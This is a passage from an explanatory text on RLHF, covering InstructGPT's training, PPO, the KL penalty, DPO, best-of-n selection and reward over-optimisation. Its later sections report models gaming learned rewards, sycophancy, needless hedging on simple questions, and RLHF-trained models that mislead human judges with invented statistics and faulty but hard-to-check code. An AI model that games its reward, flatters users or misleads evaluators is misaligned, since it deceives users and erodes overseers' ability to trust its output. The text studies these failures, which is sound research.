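Developers then use the reward model to change the policy's probabilities so that high-reward responses become more likely. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022, and Liu and colleagues write that training for modern language models typically follows the same three steps.

### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues began with GPT-3, which was trained to continue text from the internet and often continued an instruction instead of following it. When they asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story assignments. To change this, they hired about 40 contractors to write example responses and judge the model's responses.

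| Step | Prompts | What people provided | What the training changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 13,000 | A good response to each prompt | The language model |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | Rankings of several responses | The reward model |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Nothing beyond the prompts | The language model |

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, works like the original training but uses labellers' responses instead of internet text. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on these responses 16 times over. After the first pass, it became worse at predicting responses it hadn't seen, but its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. How well a model predicts a labeller's exact words is evidently a poor guide to whether people will like what it writes, so they used the reward model to choose which version to keep.

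Liu and colleagues give two reasons to train a model on preferences instead of only paying for more demonstrations. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or creativity are hard to teach through a single correct answer. Stiennon and colleagues add that imitation treats all departures from the demonstration alike. This training penalises a model as much for choosing a different synonym as for making up a fact, if the two words were equally improbable. The model also learns to imitate the bad demonstrations along with the good ones.

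The second step, described in the previous section, trains the reward model on the labellers' rankings. In the third step, the language model writes responses to customers' prompts and the reward model scores them. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses and repeat the second and third steps. OpenAI collected some comparisons this way, but most came from models that had learned only from demonstrations.

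### What PPO does in each round

The third step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. For InstructGPT, each round of PPO went like this:

1. The policy writes one response to each of 512 prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response. A program subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
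3. Another model, the value function, estimates the total reward from the prompt and the text so far. The advantage is roughly how much better the response turned out than this estimate.
4. The program changes the policy's weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

The value function is useful because rewards for different prompts aren't comparable. Without an estimate of the expected reward for each prompt, the policy would learn from the differences between prompts. OpenAI started the value function as a copy of the reward model, which already contained much of the necessary information.

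In the fourth step, PPO limits how far the policy can move before it writes new responses. For each token, a program calculates the ratio of its new probability to the probability it had when the policy wrote the response:

ρ = new probability / old probability

With A for the advantage, PPO then tries to increase

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, PPO gains nothing from raising it above 0.12. With a negative advantage, it gains nothing from lowering it below 0.08. Other tokens can still push the weights in a direction that moves the probability further, so the limit isn't strict.

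The limit is needed because the advantages are calculated for responses written by the old policy and become less reliable as the policy changes. OpenAI split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts, used each part for one update, then discarded the batch and sampled a new one. The whole run used 500 batches, or 256,000 responses, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times.

### The KL penalty and the pretraining term

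Clipping limits the change within a round, but 500 small changes can still take the policy a long way. The penalty in the second step limits the total distance. Together with a third term, it gives the full objective that OpenAI maximised:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, and r is the reward. The first average is over the prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The second is over texts z from GPT-3's original training data, and is higher the more probable those texts remain under the policy.

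Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm in the first part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

The KL divergence is 0 when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Multiplied by β, it is the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty helps keep the policy's responses varied instead of letting it settle on one, and it keeps them similar to the responses the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy.

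The four-summary example shows how the penalty works. Suppose the metric scores are the rewards, the starting model writes each summary a quarter of the time, and β is 0.1. After some training, the policy writes B half of the time, A a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. Because B has doubled in probability, its reward after the penalty is

0.85 − 0.1 × log 2 = 0.781

A is as probable as it was at the start, so it keeps its full reward of 0.80, which is now the higher of the two. C and D have become less probable, so the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.069 for each.

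Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set β to 0.02. They had tried a range of values on a smaller model and found that people liked its responses best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and rated them poorly when β was 0 or 2. The researchers set γ, the weight of the pretraining term, to 27.8. This term was meant to repair skills that the rest of the training had damaged, and it doubled the training time.

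### The best policy for a given reward

Without the pretraining term, the objective has an exact solution. Training has nothing left to gain when every response has the same reward after the penalty, because shifting probability from one to another would no longer help. Calling that shared value c,

r(x, y) − β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) = c

and solving for the policy gives

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

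Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses y. It makes the probabilities add up to 1, so c = β log Z(x).

To check that no other policy does better, one can use this formula to replace the reward in the objective. For any policy π, the objective then becomes

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part doesn't depend on π. The second is a loss that is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

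For the four summaries, with β = 0.1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Summary | Mean human score | Reward | e^(r/β) | Starting probability | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.80 | 2,981 | 0.25 | 0.368 |
| B | 70 | 0.85 | 4,915 | 0.25 | 0.607 |
| C | 60 | 0.50 | 148 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| D | 30 | 0.40 | 55 | 0.25 | 0.007 |

The expected human score rises from 62.5 to 76.9, even though the reward ranks B above A. Most of the gain comes from almost never writing C and D, which the reward ranks correctly. The best policy has an average reward of 0.82, or 0.761 after its KL penalty. A policy that always wrote B would have a higher average reward, 0.85, but its KL penalty of 0.139 would reduce that to 0.711. A weaker penalty would move the best policy closer to always writing B, and the next section discusses the consequences.

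The formula also shows what happens when people disagree. As the previous section showed, a 70% preference for one response over another makes their rewards differ by log(0.7/0.3). For two responses that started out equally probable, the best policy then writes them in the ratio

(0.7/0.3)^(1/β) to 1

With β = 1, this ratio is 70 to 30, the same as the split among labellers. With β = 0.1, it is about 4,800 to 1. A modest majority among labellers can therefore lead the model to favour the majority's choice almost every time. Real training stops well before it reaches the exact solution, so the effect is weaker in practice, but a β below 1 still amplifies the majority preference.

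Developers can't calculate the best policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ different texts of 48 tokens. PPO instead approaches the solution by trial and error.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to use the formula without ever calculating Z(x). They rearranged it to express the reward through the policy:

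r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. The loss for training a reward model then becomes a loss for training the policy itself:

L = −log σ( β log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on people's choices as one would train a reward model. Each response's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changes. In the example of the four summaries, the best policy in the table gives implicit rewards of 0.039 for A and 0.089 for B. The difference is 0.05, the same as between the original rewards.

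Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that any set of preferences that fits the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to some policy, so writing the reward this way doesn't rule out any of them. Rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt lead to the same best policy, so it doesn't matter which of them the training finds.

In each update, DPO raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. This weighting seems to matter, because a version without it could make the model produce degenerate text.

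DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. Training InstructGPT with PPO used the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function, and the policy had to keep generating new responses. DPO needs only the policy, the starting model and a stored set of comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives this simplicity and more stable training as DPO's main advantages.

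DPO mainly lacks feedback on new responses. A reward model can score whatever the policy writes as it changes, including responses to prompts that nobody has labelled, such as OpenAI's 31,000. Basic DPO learns only from the stored pairs, which another model may have written. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling the pairs from the starting model. When that isn't possible, they first train the starting model on the preferred responses, so that the stored text is typical of what it writes.

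Stored pairs can leave gaps, because the loss depends only on how the chosen response changes relative to the rejected one. Suppose the only comparison is that someone preferred A to B, and consider two possible results of training:

| | A | B | C | D | DPO loss | Expected human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 62.5 |
| Result 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.673 | 63.5 |
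| Result 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.659 | 56.5 |

The second result has the lower loss, although A has become less likely and the average summary is worse than at the start. Probability has moved to C and D, which the comparison didn't cover. Adding comparisons of A with C and D would correct this, but a real dataset can't include every response a model might come to favour. PPO would sometimes sample C or D, and a reasonable reward model would score them low.

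DPO also produces no separate reward model that a developer could use for other purposes, such as choosing between finished responses. The policy's implicit rewards could partly replace one.

### How DPO compared with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared training methods on a task where they knew the true reward. A language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a program that recognises positive text both generated the preferences and scored the results. They trained 22 models with different methods and settings, then compared the rewards at each level of KL divergence. DPO had the highest reward at every level, even compared with a version of PPO that received the program's scores directly instead of a learned reward.

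That last result means PPO must have failed to find the exact solution for the true reward, because a run that found it would have done at least as well as any other method at the same KL divergence. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap, though Rafailov and colleagues had already adjusted PPO for this task.

They then trained a model with 6 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time and the PPO summaries 57% of the time, each at its best temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the untrained model, while DPO was much less sensitive to temperature. On news articles, which were not part of this training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference and PPO won 26%.

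People also compared the two models' summaries directly, and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when prompted to judge only which better covered the important points, and 54% when prompted to consider conciseness too. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it produced better agreement with human judgements overall. Changing the prompt moved the result by 7 points, more than the 4-point gap between the two methods' scores of 61% and 57%, so those scores are weak evidence on their own.

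The film-review experiment is good evidence that DPO optimises the objective well. The dialogue experiment is a limited test of PPO, because DPO's inventors, who ran the comparison, couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to do better than its base model. They also leave open whether their results hold for models larger than 6 billion parameters. Someone with no stake in either method would still need to test whether DPO beats a carefully tuned PPO on a large chatbot.

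### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues used this as a simple way to optimise for different metrics, and Rafailov and colleagues used it to separate the quality of a reward model from the difficulties of PPO.

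Selection changes the probabilities of the responses a user sees, so it also has a KL divergence from the original model. Let u be the share of the model's responses that score lower than a given response y. Any of the n samples could be y, and y wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. If no two responses tie, selection therefore multiplies the probability of y by

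n × uⁿ⁻¹

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses:

log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u)

The winner's u is below any value t only if all n samples are, which has probability tⁿ. Under that distribution, log u averages −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

When a few responses have a large share of the probability, the same one may appear more than once among the n samples. The true divergence is then lower than the formula gives, so the formula is an upper bound. In the four-summary example with n = 4, the bound is 0.636 and the true divergence is 0.590.

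| Method | A | B | C | D | KL divergence | Average reward | Expected human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.254 | 0.684 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.590 | 0.815 | 74.3 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.607 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.608 | 0.822 | 76.9 |

Best-of-n and the best policy are close, but best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. It favours B over A as strongly as if B's reward were much higher, while the best policy also reflects how small the difference is. That helps in this example, because the reward model ranks A and B in the wrong order.

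The bound grows slowly, from 0.19 for two responses to 3.9 for 128. Rafailov and colleagues set target divergences of up to 12 for their PPO runs on film reviews. Reaching 12 with best-of-n would take about 440,000 responses to every prompt. Best-of-n is therefore a mild form of optimisation. It also uses a lot of computation, because the model must generate all n responses each time someone asks a question. Training requires a lot of computation once, but each answer afterwards takes the same amount as before.

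Selection is still a useful point of comparison. In the dialogue experiment, choosing the best response from a larger set stopped improving results at about 128 responses. The DPO model did about as well with a single response.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

Stiennon and colleagues were among the first to show that the full method could produce text people clearly preferred. They used Reddit posts whose authors had added a short summary, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would vary less. Labellers read a post and two summaries, one by a model and one by the post's author, and picked the summary that better conveyed the post to someone who hadn't read it.

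Labellers compared models' summaries with those people had written of their own posts. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences 61% of the time, and those of a model ten times as large, trained only by imitation, 43% of the time. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences did better still. When labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave its summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the imitation model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

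The summaries improved most in how much of the post's important information they covered. One post came from a 20-year-old who was nervous about his first date. His own summary mentions the beach and being terrified. The trained model's summary also mentions that the two will cycle there and that he is excited. Summary length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter models trained with and without human preferences.

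Beating the human-written summaries is less impressive than it sounds, because they were written by Reddit users who may have spent only a few seconds on them. References in other datasets can be poor too. In a standard collection of news articles, labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary.

The news articles were a better test of whether the model had learned something general. Without further training, the Reddit model summarised them almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. If it had learned only what suits Reddit posts, it would probably have done much worse.

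Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days, and labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. With these demands, Stiennon and colleagues could not put as many hours into high-quality demonstrations for the imitation model. Part of the gain may therefore come from the amount of human work rather than from the use of comparisons.

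### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the method would also work for the much wider range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. They kept some customers' prompts out of training and had labellers compare models' responses to those prompts. The labellers preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

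For the largest models, the results were:

| Comparison | How often labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after training on the demonstrations | 73% |

GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first row mostly shows that a model can be taught to follow them. The last row is the better test of training on human preferences, because the baseline model there had already learned from responses the labellers wrote themselves. Preference training still improved on that model by a wide margin.

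The test prompts could have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and got similar results. Labellers whose judgements were not used in training preferred InstructGPT about as often as the labellers who had supplied the training data.

On tasks where the response should use only information from the prompt, such as summarising, people found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. The reinforcement learning for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

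InstructGPT also hedges on some simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this, and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because they told labellers to reward responses that admit uncertainty. The reward model probably learned to favour such responses even when the answer is obvious.

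When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request, the difference disappeared, and when a prompt asked for biased text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's. The labellers had put helpfulness to the user first during training, so the model had become better at doing what people asked, even when they asked for biased text.

### Losses on other tests

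Training on preferences made the model worse at some things it could already do. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. The table gives the largest models' scores on five standard tests, where higher is better. Each test included worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | After PPO | After PPO with the pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage (F1, %) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
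| DROP: questions that need reasoning about a passage (F1, %) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a text continues (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA: true and informative answers (%) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Training with PPO alone lowered the model's scores by 18 points on SQuAD and 13 on translation. Adding the pretraining term recovered all of the SQuAD loss and most of the translation loss, and labellers liked the responses about as much as before, but the model lost some of its gain on TruthfulQA. OpenAI used this version as InstructGPT.

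Ouyang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to where it started. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to as much as 100 times its usual value never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP, and the reward fell a lot. The penalty only applies to responses to customers' prompts, so it may do little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use.

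Some of the apparent loss could come from how the tests are scored. SQuAD and DROP compare the words of an answer with a short reference answer, much as BLEU does with translations. A model that has learned to reply in fuller sentences can therefore lose points on SQuAD, DROP and translation even if its output is just as accurate. HellaSwag avoids this problem because the model only has to choose between given continuations, and PPO lowered the HellaSwag score by about 3 points.

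Programs trained to judge truthfulness measured a large gain on TruthfulQA, but human evaluators found an improvement that Ouyang and colleagues describe as small but significant.

### Human preferences beside answers a program can check

For some tasks, developers no longer need a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running tests on a piece of code. The reward might be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The policy can't exploit labellers' preference for long or confident responses, but it can still exploit a faulty test.

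The objective with the KL penalty also works for such rewards. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the probability of each correct response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the incorrect ones, and solves the problem more than 99.9% of the time. But the policy learns nothing from a problem if none of the sampled attempts is correct. A human judgement of which attempt came closest could still help.

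RLVR has become a standard method alongside RLHF. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes both as highly effective at improving language models' instruction following, safety and reasoning, though this joint credit doesn't show how much each contributes. Liu and colleagues (2026) treat RLVR as an extension of RLHF and still describe a reward model followed by policy optimisation as the standard framework for making models do what people want.

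The two methods suit different requests. About 57% of the prompts that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% were classification tasks or questions, where a program could more easily compare the response with a known answer. These figures are from 2022, and people now use language models much more for programming, where tests can check the result. But no program can verify that a story is moving or that advice is tactful, so a developer who wants to improve such responses needs human preferences or a substitute, such as another language model's preferences.

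A single request can call for both a reward model and a program. If a user wants a summary of at most 60 words, a developer can combine the reward model's score with a program's word count, but then has to decide how many words over the limit to accept for a better summary.

How much human preferences influence a particular commercial model depends on details that outsiders know only if the developer publishes them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI published the number of prompts at each step, the size of the reward model, the values of β and γ, and a survey of the labellers' backgrounds. To assess a newer model in the same way, an outsider would also need to know how many of its training prompts had checkable answers, how the developer weighted the two kinds of reward, and whether people or other models supplied the preferences. An outsider who knows only the name of the training method can infer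 little about whose judgements shaped the model.

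## What goes wrong when a model is optimised against a learned score

A metric or reward model can agree well with people in tests and still be a bad target for training. Researchers usually test it on texts that language models ordinarily write, and average the agreement over all of them. Training then makes high-scoring texts more common, including those that score higher than they deserve, so errors that barely affected the average can appear in most of the output. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the score after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped rising.

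### Why a valid score can be a bad target

In the four-summary example, the metric's only mistake is to rank B above A. The formula from the previous section gives the best policy for each value of β, the weight of the KL penalty. A smaller β allows stronger optimisation.

| β | KL divergence from the start | Probability of A | Probability of B | Expected metric score | Expected human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
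| Start | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.638 | 62.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.378 | 0.486 | 0.778 | 74.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.368 | 0.607 | 0.822 | 76.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.836 | 75.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.850 | 70.1 |

At first, the policy improves mainly by avoiding C and D. Once these have almost disappeared, it can raise the metric score further only by writing B instead of A, which lowers the human score. The metric score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at the metric would miss the decline.

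The human score stays above its starting value because B is a decent summary. A rare bad text could do much more damage. Suppose the original model also writes a summary E once in 10,000 attempts, and people score it 5 while the metric scores it 0.95. A validation set of 1,000 summaries would have a less than 10% chance of including E, and even if it did, one such text would hardly change the metric's measured agreement with people. The best policy would write E only about 0.2% of the time with β = 0.05, but about 90% of the time with β = 0.01, which would bring the expected human score down to about 12.

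Training can only favour a kind of response if the policy writes it at some point, but large training runs sample enough text to include rare kinds. InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning, so a kind that occurs once in 10,000 responses would have appeared about 26 times.

### Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated human

To find out when quality starts to fall, researchers need many human judgements of responses from different points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They treated its scores as the true quality of a response and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

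The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. When they optimised a language model against one of them, that reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

Two simple formulas fitted the gold score well, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

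Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's average gold score is set to 0. The coefficient a reflects how much quality improves at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. By the best-of-n formula for KL divergence, reaching it means choosing among about 150 responses. The gold score would return to 0 at d = 4, which means choosing among about 24 million. With these values, someone using best-of-n would therefore probably waste computation long before making the output worse than it was originally.

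Reinforcement learning can go much further from the starting model. Its formula peaks at

d = e^(a/b − 1)

and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, so the fit alone is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it still predicted the gold score well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

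Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* could stay the same for all sizes while *b* fell as size increased. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were hardly better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the gold score, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

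There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons resist over-optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. Developers can therefore use ordinary validation to learn something about how a reward model will behave as an optimisation target, but not to determine how far they can safely optimise.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that both exploited the reward model's mistakes at about the same rate. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the learned score and the gold score was nearly the same for both. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better. The comparison covered only two sizes, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

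### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in a reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If a response scores some number of points above average, its expected true quality is above average by

points above average × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

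If quality has a variance of 100 and the score's error has a variance of 25, a response that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 8 points above average in quality. A higher score still means better quality on average.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. They use length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in that data, and at some point the extra text no longer helps. They had seen this in other experiments with InstructGPT-style training, where policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

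A policy could also deliberately manipulate its reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

The simulation has other limits. The gold reward model and the small ones have the same kind of architecture, so they may make similar mistakes, which would make the small ones look safer than they are. The gold reward model's scores are also correct by definition, while real labellers make mistakes. Later studies have looked at over-optimisation with human raters and with translation metrics in actual use.

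### Translation systems tuned on metrics

Developers of translation systems can use a metric to reward the system during training, select training data, or choose between candidate translations. Evaluating the system with the same metric will then probably overstate its quality.

COMET-22 agreed with people better once Lavie and colleagues left out the WMT25 systems that developers might have tuned on metrics. The remaining systems were mostly general language models and public translation services. The table shows the same comparison for other kinds of metric, using soft pairwise accuracy at system level.

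| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to have been tuned on metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

MetricX-25 also improved, while chrF, which few developers optimise for today, hardly changed. Several LLM judges did worse on the smaller set of systems, which suggests that the improvements didn't come from that set being easier to rank, as an easier set should have improved most metrics' results.

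Scores on the translation-only sentinel improved most, although developers have little reason to tune on this deliberately limited metric. The sentinel uses the same encoder as COMET-22 and was also trained on WMT ratings, so tuning on one metric probably inflates the scores of similar metrics.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, influences both a system's output and its evaluation. In one experiment, a translation model wrote 20 candidates for each source text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding then scored each candidate against the others as if they were references, and kept the one with the best average score. For comparison, the model also produced one translation by taking the most probable token at every step. The table gives the results for English–Chinese.

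| How the translation was chosen | chrF | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 |

COMET and BLEURT scores each rose only when that same metric was used to select the translations. In the other three language directions, however, trained metrics gave the selected translations higher scores even when a different trained metric had been used to select them. A developer who selected translations with COMET and checked them with BLEURT would usually have seen what looked like independent confirmation. But Pombal and colleagues also found that selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET's scores, though less than selecting with COMET did.

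LLM judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a language model built for judging, selected Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Metrics alone can't show which translations were better, since chrF may give low scores to good translations that use unexpected words. WMT's 2024 competition also collected human judgements. One system, Tower-v2, had used COMET to choose its translations. Automatic metrics ranked it first in all 11 language pairs, but human judges did not rank it first in all of them.

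Interference was weaker when metrics were used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples, using different metrics to select them from 10 million. Each metric's best score went to the model trained on the examples selected with it, but on most metrics, selected data led to better scores than random data. In this experiment, the metrics could be used to show that filtering worked, but not which metric was best for filtering.

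### Sycophancy and small preferences

Careful human evaluation could expose the problem in these translation examples. It is harder to detect when the score inherits a weakness from the raters, because the people who check the finished model may share it.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested whether human preferences encourage it. The researchers labelled pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data with 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices. A preference model, as Anthropic calls its reward models, also favoured truthful responses, all else being equal, so it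 didn't reward only flattery.

A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), takes into account whether the user's claim is valid, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophantic. In three sets of human preferences, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The study concludes that preference data can encourage unwarranted agreement, but only in some situations, depending on the subject and on how people gave their judgements.

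Even a weak bias in the data can become a strong bias in the model, because optimisation with a β below 1 amplifies preferences, as the previous section showed. If people choose an agreeable answer over a candid one 55% of the time, and the model originally writes each equally often, the best policy with β = 0.1 gives the agreeable answer 88% of the time.

### Answers that convince without being right

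*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimising a model makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. The study used tasks with known answers, so it could compare people's judgement of a response with whether the response was correct.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question, and argued for it. The researchers trained it with PPO using two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote programs and received a reward of 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

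The programming reward was meant to imitate people, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. It correlated with human judgements at 0.59, which is excellent by the usual standards of metric validation and almost as high as the correlation between two people, 0.63. Actual correctness, measured by the full set of tests, correlated with human judgements at only 0.49.

The researchers then asked 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and 10 students who knew Python, to judge the models' output. They had 3 minutes per answer and 10 minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The figures are percentages before and after reinforcement learning. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

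| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong human judgements | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. People approved of the output more because they accepted more wrong answers. With the first reward model, their judgements became less accurate than random guessing.

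One trained model supported a wrong claim about academic publishing with invented statistics and quotations, and a reader cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but its errors were harder to notice.

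Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the results don't seem to come from a few gullible judges. The judges didn't become careless either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and people were misled far less often, so the flawed rewards appear to be the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

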